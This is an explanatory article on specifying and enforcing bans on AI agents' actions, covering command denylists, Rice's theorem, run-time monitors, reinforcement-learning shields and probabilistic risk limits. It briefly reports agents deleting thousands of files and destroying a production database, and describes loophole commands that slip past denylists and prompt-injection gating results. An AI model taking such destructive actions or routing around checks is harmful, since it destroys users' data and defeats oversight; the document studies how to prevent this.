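# Defining forbidden actions for AI agents: precise enough to check, loose enough to leave the agent useful

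## What it takes to define a forbidden class of actions

An AI agent is a program that chooses and takes actions to carry out a task, such as moving a robot arm, steering a car, or running commands on someone's computer. People who deploy agents nearly always forbid some actions. A ban defines those actions in a form that some mechanism can apply. Work on bans comes from control engineering, from computer security, where operating systems have long restricted what programs may do to files, and from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and may try something dangerous along the way. A ban should be precise enough for a machine to check and loose enough for the agent to do its job. These aims conflict, mostly because a machine can seldom easily measure the harm people care about.

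### One instruction, three bans

An agent that manages files on a Unix computer might be told "do not delete anything important". An engineer can define this ban in terms of the text of commands, the effects on files, or what the user authorised.

The ban on text might refuse any command that contains `rm -rf`, the usual way to remove a folder and everything in it. This is a syntactic ban, meaning that it depends only on the form of an action. Denylists of shell commands work this way. A checker needs only the command, not knowledge of the disk, the user or the task. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, point out that a simple automaton can check a text against a list of banned phrases in as many steps as the text has characters. But a three-line Python script can remove the same folder, and a command that overwrites each file with nothing can erase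 its contents. Each is a loophole action, one that the ban doesn't cover but that has the effect the ban's author wanted to prevent. The ban also stops the agent from using `rm -rf` to clear out temporary build files, or from searching a manual for that phrase.

A semantic ban concerns what an action does to the world, whatever form the action takes. Here it might forbid any action that removes or overwrites a file in the user's documents folder. This covers the Python script, but the checker has to determine what a command will do, which files exist, and where each path leads. Tracing paths is harder than it sounds because Windows has junctions, which are folder entries that redirect to another folder. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* shows the damage that mishandling them can do.

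The folder is also only a stand-in for importance. A more faithful ban, "no file that someone will need may become unrecoverable", would require knowing what is backed up and what people will need. The harm can also depend on which copy the agent changes. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. The same deletion would have done little harm on a test database.

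Under the remaining version, the agent may delete only what the user has permitted it to delete. The same action can be harmless or harmful depending on whether it was authorised, so a checker cannot judge it by inspecting only the action and its effects. The check must also cover who gave the instruction and what it allowed. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have access to nothing else. Nobody could have written that permission in advance, because it depends on the request, and a follow-up request to summarise the issue changes it.

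Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, isolated the role of an instruction's source using 123 pairs of tool calls (requests by an agent to an outside program) that were identical byte for byte. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted text that a tool had returned. A judge that sees only the action must score 50% on such pairs. When also given the source of the instruction, a language model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as more suspect in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 56.1%, which suggests it hardly used the source.

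### The two errors

Let $H$ be the set of harmful actions and $D$ the set of actions the ban covers. The set $H \setminus D$, harmful actions outside the ban, is missed harm. The set $D \setminus H$, harmless actions inside it, is over-restriction. Dividing by the size of the relevant group turns these into rates:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{|H \setminus D|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{|D \setminus H|}{\text{number of harmless actions}}.$$

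Suppose the file agent has 1,000 possible actions, 20 of which would destroy something important. One engineer writes a rule based on the text of commands, and another writes one based on the location of the files.

| | Text rule | Location rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actions banned | 60 | 150 |
| Harmful actions caught | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Harmful actions missed | 8 | 0 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 48 of 980 (4.9%) | 130 of 980 (13.3%) |

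Moving from the text rule to the location rule bans 90 more actions, of which 8 are harmful and 82 harmless. If the agent were equally likely to attempt any action, the location rule would be worth having when one missed deletion is worse than about ten needless refusals, as it easily is for important files. But even with the location rule, 130 of the 150 banned actions are harmless, because harmful actions are rare.

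Agents do not pick actions at random. If one of the 48 harmless actions is a clean-up command that a developer needs forty times a day, 4.9% badly understates the nuisance. If someone is trying to get files deleted, the eight uncovered actions are the ones that matter. Amer and colleagues show that if an adversary is present with probability $\alpha$, then gets a forbidden output past the checker with probability $\sigma$, and causes a loss of at least $\lambda$, the expected loss is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, however small the checker's average error in ordinary use.

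It is easy to avoid over-restriction by banning nothing, or to avoid missing harmful actions by banning everything. Engineers want to know a mechanism's permissiveness, which is how much it still allows. The most permissive safe mechanism blocks only what it must to prevent harm. Ray measured how far a real gate can fall short of that. On a test in which hidden instructions tried to hijack an agent, the gate cut successful attacks from 45 in 949 runs to 4. It also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

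### Three claims behind the word "verified"

An engineer who reports having verified a ban may be making any of three claims, and they differ a good deal in strength.

At minimum, a checker must be able to decide whether a given action belongs to the forbidden class $D$. This is trivial for the text rule. For the location rule, the checker must work out which files a command touches, and for a ban on unauthorised deletion, it must interpret what the user asked for.

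Whether enforcement prevents every action in the forbidden class $D$ from taking effect, in every run, depends on the mechanism as well as the definition. Schneider (2000) writes in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a run-time mechanism needs correct and complete information about the steps the program takes, the power to stop the program, and isolation so that the program cannot tamper with the mechanism. *Intent Formalization* (2026), a paper on turning what people want into checkable specifications, explains that tests offer weaker support than a proof because they cover finitely many inputs, while a proof covers all of them.

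If a ban concerns consequences, proving that it holds also requires a world model, which describes states, actions and their consequences. For the file agent, this would be a tree of folders plus a rule for what each command does to the tree. A shield, a component that removes or replaces an agent's unsafe actions, relies on such a model. The proof covers every run that the model describes, but if the modeller left out junctions, a valid proof doesn't rule out the agent deleting protected files through one.

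People usually want to know that the ban captures the harm, meaning that $H$ lies inside $D$ and $D$ contains little else. Nobody can prove this from the ban alone, because the ban defines $D$ but not $H$. Suppose the user moves an irreplaceable manuscript from the documents folder to the desktop. The location rule is unchanged and every proof about its enforcement remains valid, but deleting the manuscript is now a harmful action outside the ban. Since the same premises still hold after the move, they cannot imply that the ban covers all harm. A proof would need a separate formal definition of harm, and someone would then have to establish that this definition matches what the user cares about.

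Software verification has run into this gap repeatedly. In an example from *claimcheck* (2026), an engineer wants a program that sorts a list and specifies that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets that specification. Larger systems have the same problem. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites an earlier tool, IronSpec, that found ten specification bugs in six systems verified in the programming language Dafny, each of which let an incorrect program pass. Schneider likewise notes that a ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if its author has identified every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

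Guarantees in research on agents also hold only relative to the policy as written. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proves that its gate is as permissive as the encoded policy allows, but expressly does not claim that the policy is complete. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context in a way that formal policy languages cannot express. Engineers can still gather evidence that a formal rule matches the informal requirement. Schneider suggests deriving consequences from the rule and running it on scenarios to look for results that conflict with the requirement. In *claimcheck*, a language model translates the specification back into plain English without seeing the original request, so it cannot fill in what the engineer forgot to write.

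### Rice's theorem

Deciding whether something belongs to a forbidden class can be impossible. Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that if a question about what programs do when they run has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can read an arbitrary program and always answer it correctly. The theorem doesn't cover questions about how a program is written, such as whether its text contains `rm`. Rice's original version concerns the results that programs return. Amer and colleagues restate it for the actions that programs perform. An agent's owner needs this version because a program can delete a folder without returning anything.

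Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, explains the reason with a program that solves a puzzle and then opens a safe. The file agent's equivalent would search for a solution to a puzzle and delete the documents folder if it found one. This program is harmless exactly when the search never ends. A checker that could correctly sort all such programs could therefore also determine, for every search, whether it runs forever. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do that.

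One of Pérez-Acle's example programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Since no counterexample exists below $4 \times 10^{18}$, the program will pass any test of practical length, but proving it safe would require proving the conjecture. Watching a program will reveal a forbidden action if one occurs, but no finite period of watching can prove that one never will.

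The theorem applies only when programs can be arbitrary, and many bans do not involve such programs. If a world model has finitely many states, a checker can trace every transition and find all the states from which a deletion can follow. A program with $m$ bits of state has at most $2^m$ configurations, and once a deterministic program repeats one, it will do nothing new. The question is therefore decidable, though perhaps not in a useful amount of time. Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, an always-correct checker needs a number of steps that grows like $2^m$.

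Checking what an agent's commands will do is also decidable if the command language is restricted enough. If an agent can only list, copy and move files, with no loops, a checker can work out what each command does from its text and the state of the disk. The Linux kernel applies a version of this idea to eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the kernel. Its verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) presents a choice between restricting what the agent can express and accepting that no general check of its programs' behaviour exists. No such check exists for an agent with an ordinary command shell, because the shell will run any program the agent writes.

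Rules this cautious also reject some safe machines. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens with small finite machines by applying the crudest safe rule available, which admits a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and only 47.3% of those with five.

Rice's theorem does not establish how often a checker will err in practice. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs whose status was settled, a 128-step test run caught every unsafe one. Most programs that defeat checkers were built to do so.

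### What a monitor can enforce

One way to avoid Rice's theorem is to have a monitor halt the agent just before a banned action, instead of predicting what the agent will do. Amer and colleagues show that if the ban is a list of actions and the monitor can observe and stop every action the agent takes, enforcement is exact, meaning that no banned action occurs and no compliant run ends early. The exception is an action whose harm lies in its content. Writing a file is an ordinary action, but the file may be a script that another program later runs. Unless a monitor also covers that program, someone has to judge the script in advance, and Rice's theorem applies again.

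Schneider worked out which policies monitors of this type can enforce. A monitor observes a single run up to the present moment, so it must evaluate that run without comparing it to other possible runs. It cannot allow a violation on the grounds that later steps may correct it, because the run might end first. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which say that something bad never happens and whose violation always shows up in a finite stretch of the run. One example is the ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor records whether a read has occurred and halts the program at the first attempt to send after it.

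A monitor that can only stop a run cannot enforce a guarantee that every customer who pays will receive the service. This guarantee is not a safety property, because the seller may still deliver at any moment after the payment. The monitor therefore never has grounds to intervene, and halting the seller would only make delivery impossible. Ray applies this result to gates on agents' tool calls, using the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". A mechanism that held the payment back until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but Ray's gates must pass or refuse an irreversible payment immediately. The monitor in *Soteria* (2026), a system for safe planning by language-model agents, accordingly checks safety rules before each tool call and checks "eventually" obligations when the task is complete.

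Adding a deadline to a promise that something will eventually happen turns it into a safety property, because a finite record can show that the deadline was missed. Schneider observes that a monitor can stop a program from taking more than a set number of steps but cannot stop time from passing, so a limit in seconds can be a safety property that no monitor can enforce.

Safety properties also make it tempting to restrict an agent too much, because a monitor that forbids more than it needs to, or even forbids everything, still enforces the original policy. Being able to halt a program is useful only where halting is harmless. It usually is for the file agent, since the remaining files stay where they are. But halting the controller of a fast-moving car leaves the car moving, so a ban on collisions has to cover the earlier actions that make a collision unavoidable.

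## Shields that rule out every step towards an unavoidable accident

In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward. An engineer can attach a large penalty to crashing, but the learner has to crash to discover it, and may well crash again. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts a shield between the learner and its environment. The engineer writes down what must never happen and roughly how the environment behaves. An algorithm uses this to work out, before any learning starts, which actions to ban in which situations. In one of the paper's examples, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

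### The rule, the model and the game

Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The learner controls the inlet valve and tries to keep the heating bill low, without knowing in advance how the bill depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in position for at least three seconds after each switch.

Alshiekh and colleagues write this rule in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $G$ means "at every step from now on" and $X$ means "at the next step", with one step per second:

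$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0) \wedge G(\text{level} < 100) \\
& \wedge\ G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big) \\
& \wedge\ G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Under the second line, if a valve closes in the next second, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. Every part of the formula is a safety property in Schneider's sense.

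The world model is deliberately crude. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, a closed one lets in nothing, and people draw off between 0 and 1 litre a second. The model has no probabilities and leaves out the heater. It may include events that never happen, as long as it includes every event that does.

To apply the rule, the shield has to track the water level, in 100 bands of one litre, and the condition of the valve. The valve is open or closed and must stay that way for 2, 1 or 0 more seconds, which makes six conditions and 600 states in all. One more state for a broken rule and another for behaviour that contradicts the model bring the total to the 602 that Alshiekh and colleagues report. They treat these states as positions in a game. The agent opens or closes the valve, and its opponent, the environment, picks any inflow and outflow that the model permits. The agent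 wins if the rule is never broken, whatever the environment picks.

### Working backwards from the accident

The algorithm starts with $W_0$, the set of all states in which the rule is still intact. It then shrinks this set in rounds:

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{there is an action } a \text{ with } \mathrm{Next}(s,a) \subseteq W_i \,\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Next}(s,a)$ is the set of all states that the model allows after action $a$ in state $s$. A state stays in the set after a round if the agent has at least one action that keeps every possible next state inside the current set. The algorithm stops at the first round that removes nothing, and it always reaches one because the number of states is finite. Game theorists call the remaining set $W$ the winning region. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues note in their 2024 review, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that the computation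 takes time proportional to the size of the model.

The shield then allows action $a$ in state $s$ exactly when $\mathrm{Next}(s,a) \subseteq W$. Every state in $W$ has such an action, since otherwise the last round would have removed that state. An agent that starts in $W$ therefore always has an allowed action.

The tank's upper limit can be worked through in whole litres. If the tank holds 98 litres and the valve must stay open for one more second, 2 litres may flow in and none out, bringing the level to 100. The agent cannot prevent this, so round one removes the state. Round two removes the state with 96 litres and two more seconds to stay open, because it can lead to the first. At 94 litres, with the valve closed and free to move, opening it could lead to 96 litres with two seconds to go. The shield therefore bans opening, but the state remains because leaving the valve closed is safe.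 At 93 litres, opening the valve is allowed because the level can reach at most 99 before the agent may close it again. This reproduces the published result, a shield that never lets the valve open above 93 litres.

The shield bans opening the valve at 94 litres because the agent cannot close it again for three seconds, and by then an overflow may be unavoidable. Opening it does no immediate harm, since the tank has room for six more litres, and the tank will not overflow at all if someone is running a bath. A monitor that checked only the current level would not flag a problem until the agent could no longer prevent the overflow. Similarly, the shield bans closing the valve below 4 litres, because three seconds of use could drain 3 litres and leave the tank dry.

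### Why no safe shield can allow more

If the shield bans an action in a state inside $W$, then in the model that action can lead to a state $t$ outside $W$. Either the rule is already broken in $t$, or the algorithm removed $t$ in some round because every action available there had a possible outcome already outside the set. In the second case, whatever the agent does in $t$ can lead to a state at least one round closer to the accident, and because the number of rounds is finite, a series of such outcomes eventually breaks the rule. So no mechanism that allows the banned action can guarantee the rule, however carefully it behaves afterwards. The shield bans only such actions, so it is the most permissive safe mechanism for that model.

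Alshiekh and colleagues prove this by constructing an environment that fits the model and in which every outcome the model allows has a positive probability. If the shield allowed a banned action in that environment, the learner would have a positive chance of breaking the rule later, no matter what it did next.

The proof has to hold for every possible outcome, however unlikely. Koenighofer and colleagues concede that this worst-case approach can be overly conservative. A delivery drone, for instance, may be unable to rule out a collision with other aircraft if these can fly erratically enough. The algorithm would then remove even the drone's starting state, and no shield would exist. An engineer would have to weaken the rule or accept a small probability of harm, as with shields that have a risk limit.

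### Listing safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the learner a list of allowed actions at each step. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the learner choose and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. With 94 litres in the tank, a pre-shield would offer only "close", while a post-shield would change the learner's choice to "close" if it chose "open".

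Pre-shielding lets the learner choose among safe actions, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that several popular algorithms have versions that do. Post-shielding works with any agent, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield. However, the action it substitutes for an unsafe one may be a poor choice for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the learner rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

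When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the learner can either record a penalty for the action it chose or give that action the reward that the replacement earned. If it uses the replacement's reward, the final policy may still make many unsafe choices that the shield silently corrects. Penalties do not guarantee that the learner drops every unsafe choice either, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

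Standard learning algorithms are proven to converge on the best policy if the environment is a Markov decision process, meaning that the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action. The proofs still hold with a shield if it and the environment together form such a process. The shield must respond to the same situation in the same way throughout training, with fixed odds for any random choice among replacement actions. If an engineer keeps adjusting the shield during training, the proofs no longer apply. The learner must also see the shield's own state, such as how much longer the valve has to stay put. Otherwise the same choice at the same water level could have different results for reasons the learner couldn't see. Under these conditions the learner converges on the best policy that the shield permits, which may not be the best one overall.

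### From toy problems to billions of states

Alshiekh and colleagues ran the first experiments, which were small, on an ordinary desktop computer. The Pac-Man task comes from the version they published in 2018.

| Task | What the shield had to prevent | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid | Hitting walls; staying on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s | Faster learning; only unshielded robots had negative rewards |
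| Robot in a 15×9 grid | Hitting walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | Only the shield with a ranking of three actions and no penalties led to the best route |
| Car driving round a block | Hitting walls | 2 s | Never crashed; the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| Water tank | Overflow, running dry, switching too soon | Under 1 s | Both learners found the best policy, the shielded one much sooner |
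| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Running out of oxygen; surfacing early without divers | Not given | Same performance, no violations |
| Pac-Man-like maze | Collision with the ghost | Under 7 s | Cleared the maze from the first episode |

Shielding usually sped up learning because the learner spent no time on actions that ended in a crash. On the larger grid, the robot stayed safe but settled on a worse route when it proposed only one action per step or was penalized for corrected actions.

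We can learn little from these results about how hard it is to get a good model, because the experimenters already had one. In the grid worlds the model was exact. In *Seaquest* the learner saw only the picture on the screen, while the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would have to estimate these from sensors. Koenighofer and colleagues likewise point out that a shield can keep a machine out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a camera system has recognised the obstacle.

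By 2024, according to one review, shields could handle environments with billions of states. Much of this comes from leaving out of the model whatever doesn't affect safety. A model of a delivery drone can omit the temperature and the drone's destination, which are relevant to the learner but not to the safety rule. Researchers have also built shields for machines whose positions and speeds vary continuously, for groups of agents, and for agents that see only part of their surroundings. In the last case, computing exactly which actions are safe is hard or even impossible, so the shield also blocks some safe actions.

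In the reviewers' own demonstration, a drone delivered packages while a second drone got in its way. They modelled the second drone as trying to collide, so that the guarantee would hold whatever the second drone did. Over five training runs, the shielded learner never broke the safety rule and converged in a fraction of the unshielded learner's time. The unshielded learner eventually earned a similar reward, but after many violations.

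### When the model is too coarse or leaves something out

"Most permissive" means most permissive for the given model. Suppose the engineer knows only that an open valve lets in at most 5 litres a second. Three seconds could then add 15 litres, so the shield would ban opening the valve above 84 litres instead of 93. If the true flow never exceeds 2 litres a second, every refusal between 85 and 93 litres is unnecessary, even though the proof is correct. If the engineer allows for 40 litres a second, opening the valve is unsafe at every level, but keeping it closed lets the tank run dry. The algorithm then removes every state, so no shield exists.

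Leaving a hazard out of the model has the opposite effect. Suppose the valve sometimes sticks open for an extra second, but the model omits this. The proof then holds only for a tank whose valve never sticks. In the real tank, the shield lets the valve open at 93 litres, the level reaches 99, the agent orders the valve to close, and the tank overflows at 101.

A less serious fault can be just as damaging. If the valve sticks open at 60 litres, the level rises while the valve is supposedly closed, which contradicts the model, and the shield moves to a state reserved for such cases. Alshiekh and colleagues call it a "paradise state" and count it as won for the agent, because a shield need only work in environments that fit its model. The shield therefore permits everything from then on, including opening the valve at 99 litres. Engineers who use this construction need a separate fallback. Koenighofer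 and colleagues suggest a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing, for a machine that is outside the winning region.

### Proofs for advanced AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building the same kind of guarantee for AI systems powerful enough to cause catastrophes. The design has three parts: a safety specification, a world model, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in the modelled world. In the tank example, these are the temporal-logic formula, the bounds on the flow of water, and the algorithm that solves the game. The verifier may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a yes-or-no proof.

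One objection is that the world may be too complex to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies, the first of which is that a model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a rule proved for $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. This guarantee accounts for errors in the model, but it can be weak. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per step, it is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Someone also has to justify the value of $\epsilon$, which is hard for the same reason that building an adequate model is hard.

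Their second reply is that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world, so good models must be possible. That does not give people a model they can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to make an accurate model of human behaviour interpretable, and suggest listing a range of things a person might do and checking them all, much as the tank model does with the demand for water. Their third reply, which seems to me the strongest of the three, is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions and a world model at least makes them explicit.

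 Explicit assumptions can at least be criticised, and sensors can test some of them.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply only to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance, but this covered only bugs in the code, and by one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Biology is harder still, because predicting what a new virus does to a person would, Dickson says, require simulating an entire body of some 36 trillion cells over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with a world model, someone must still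 show that the model matches reality.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any protein that a DNA sequence codes for could help a virus through the outer membrane of a human cell. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone, so the check does not require simulating a human body. Ammann admits that this test would also block some helpful gene therapies. The test also misses a case Dickson mentions, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert harmful DNA directly into a cell without a virus.

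It is easy to make a model true by having it allow for almost anything, but the tank with an inflow of 40 litres a second shows that such a model can rule out everything the system could do. The dispute is therefore about whether a model can be loose enough to be true and still tight enough to leave the system something to do. One reader of Ammann's essay called the idea that this is feasible "risible", and another asked what such a model of human psychology would look like. The essay recommends the approach for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as controlling electrical grids, and advises against it for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do.

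Ammann, Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that compare the running system with its model and hand over to a simpler backup controller when the two diverge. In one such design, the advanced controller may act freely as long as the backup could still bring the system to safety. This condition is easier to check than the full winning region, but it bans more actions, because the backup may be unable to recover from a state that another controller could handle. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model being accurate and the monitor tests whether it is. The reader who found the modelling claim laughable had thought a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. However, the monitor can detect an error too late. If a valve sticks when the tank holds 99 litres, the error in the model shows only as the tank overflows.

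Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put the proposal into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million (ARIA 2025). In November 2025 ARIA said it had dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research because it expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the necessary capabilities soon. The programme originally covered physical systems as well, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists cybersecurity first among the applications. The method suits software better than biological viruses, because a program is already a formal object and its model can follow the code line by line. Even so, the model can leave out a hazard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

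## Shields that allow a limited chance of harm

When outcomes are random, a shield that bans every action with any chance of causing harm can leave an agent with almost nothing to do. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tests such a shield on a simulated agent in a corridor of 15 cells, some of them slippery, with a pit to avoid. The shield allowed only 2% of the agent's choices. Without a shield, the agent would have had a 12.5% chance of falling into the pit, so anyone willing to accept a 20% risk would not have needed to block any of its moves.

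An engineer can instead set a limit on the probability of harm, but shields then lose a guarantee they had under the stricter rule.

### From possible outcomes to probable ones

The world model must now include probabilities, so it is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a starting state $s_0$, the actions available in each state, and the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Some states, such as the pit, count as bad. A policy is safe under the limit $\nu$ if the probability of ever entering a bad state is at most $\nu$.

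Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from state $s$. The risk of an action is then the chance of harm if the agent takes it and behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s')$$

The simplest shield is a map from each state to a set of allowed actions, namely those whose risk is at most some threshold $\theta$:

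$$\text{Allowed}(s) = \{\, a : \text{risk}(s,a) \le \theta \,\}$$

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a Python library that computes such shields. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones, since the agent has to act.

Jansen and colleagues used a relative threshold in a 2020 paper, first circulated in 2018 as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Their shield compares each action with the safest one in the same state. It allows an action if $\delta$ times its risk is no more than the lowest risk available, so $\delta = 0.5$ permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest. At $\delta = 1$ it allows only the safest actions, and at $\delta = 0$ it blocks nothing. When the agent has a risk-free action, the lowest risk is zero, so the shield bans every risky action at any $\delta$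 above 0. Heck and colleagues found that it did so throughout their experiments.

### Two shortcuts on one route

Suppose a delivery robot's route has two shortcuts, each with a 6% chance of a crash, and the owner accepts a 10% chance of a crash per delivery. The robot stays within the limit if it takes only one shortcut, but taking both raises the chance of a crash to $1 - 0.94^2 = 11.6\%$.

A shield with a 10% threshold checks each shortcut separately and lets the robot take both. With a 5% threshold, it blocks both, although taking just one would have been fine. No threshold on single actions gets this right, because neither shortcut is too risky by itself, but the policy of taking both is.

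The more actions an agent takes, the further its total risk can exceed the threshold. Under a 1% threshold, an agent can take 50 actions in a row that each carry a new 0.9% risk, for a total risk of 36%. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shield provably enforces its threshold, which is true of each action judged alone. Heck and colleagues point out that shields of this kind do not guarantee a limit on risk over the whole run.

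A shield can solve the shortcut problem by recording what the robot has done and allowing the second shortcut only if the robot skipped the first. Heck and colleagues therefore define a shield more broadly, as a function of the whole history of a run, including the probabilities the agent used whenever it chose at random.

### Why memory is not enough

Now suppose the robot has an equal chance of being sent down a north road or a south road. Each road has a shortcut with a 20% risk of a crash, and a safe detour. The limit is still 10%.

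| Policy | Chance of a crash | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut on the north road only | ½ × 20% = 10% | Yes |
| Shortcut on the south road only | ½ × 20% = 10% | Yes |
| Shortcut on whichever road comes up | 20% | No |

An ideal shield would leave the two safe policies alone and correct the unsafe one. Suppose the robot is on the north road and proposes the shortcut. If the shield blocks it, the shield also interferes with a safe robot that would take only the north shortcut. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the shortcut on the south road, or a robot that takes both would exceed the limit. But this interferes with a safe robot that would take only the south shortcut.

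So no shield can keep every policy within the limit without interfering with some safe policy. Heck and colleagues prove that such a counterexample exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. Their own example has a 50% limit and shortcuts that always end in harm, but the argument is the same.

A faster computer or a better world model would not help, because the shield observes only one run and would need information about what the robot would have done on the other road. If the limit is zero, the shield doesn't need that information, because a risky shortcut on the north road is unacceptable whatever the robot would do on the south road. That is why shields that rule out all harm can also be maximally permissive.

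### Assuming the best or the worst

Since a shield cannot observe the other branches, its designer has to make an assumption about them. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield works as if the agent would behave as safely as possible on every branch it did not enter. For an agent that doesn't choose at random, the shield keeps this running total:

$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k} \Pr(\text{run so far at step } k)\,\big[\text{risk}(s_k,a_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big]$$

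Each term is the extra risk of a choice over the safest one, multiplied by the probability of reaching that choice. The shield replaces a choice with a safest action if the choice would push the total above $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$. On the route with two shortcuts, the first adds 6% and the second would add 0.94 × 6%, so the shield correctly blocks the second. On the forked route, either shortcut adds only ½ × 20% = 10%. The shield allows both, so a robot that always takes the shortcut crashes 20% of the time. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it ensures only that the choices in any one run could have come from a safe policy.

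The pessimistic shield works as if the agent would behave as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It allows a risky choice only if the agent has already been cautious enough to keep even that worst case within the limit. On the forked route, it blocks both shortcuts. On the single route, it blocks the first shortcut, because the robot might also take the second, and then allows the second. It always keeps the agent within the limit, but it also blocks many safe policies.

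Saturated shields lie between these. They stay within the limit but could not allow any other policy without exceeding it. For the forked route, one saturated shield allows only the north shortcut and another only the south. Others divide the allowance, for example by letting the robot take the north shortcut up to 30% of the time and the south one up to 70%. There is no mathematical reason to prefer any of these shields, so someone has to decide which shortcut is worth more.

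Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly. Their method approaches one by starting with the strictest shield and going through a log of the agent's past choices. It adds a choice to the allowed set if the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield permits stays within the limit. The order of the log matters, because accepting a pointless risk early can leave no room under the limit for a useful one later.

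The method can also operate while the agent is working, as long as it updates the shield only between runs. A shield that updated during a run would allow the north shortcut whenever the robot went north and the south shortcut whenever it went south, so the risk would return to 20%.

The experiments covered three navigation tasks and one power-management task. The table shows the navigation results under a 20% limit for an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety. Each cell gives the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed, then the resulting probability of harm.

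| Task | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 100%; 12.5% | 2.0%; 0% | 2.0%; 0% | 100%; 12.5% | 96.8%; 12.5% |
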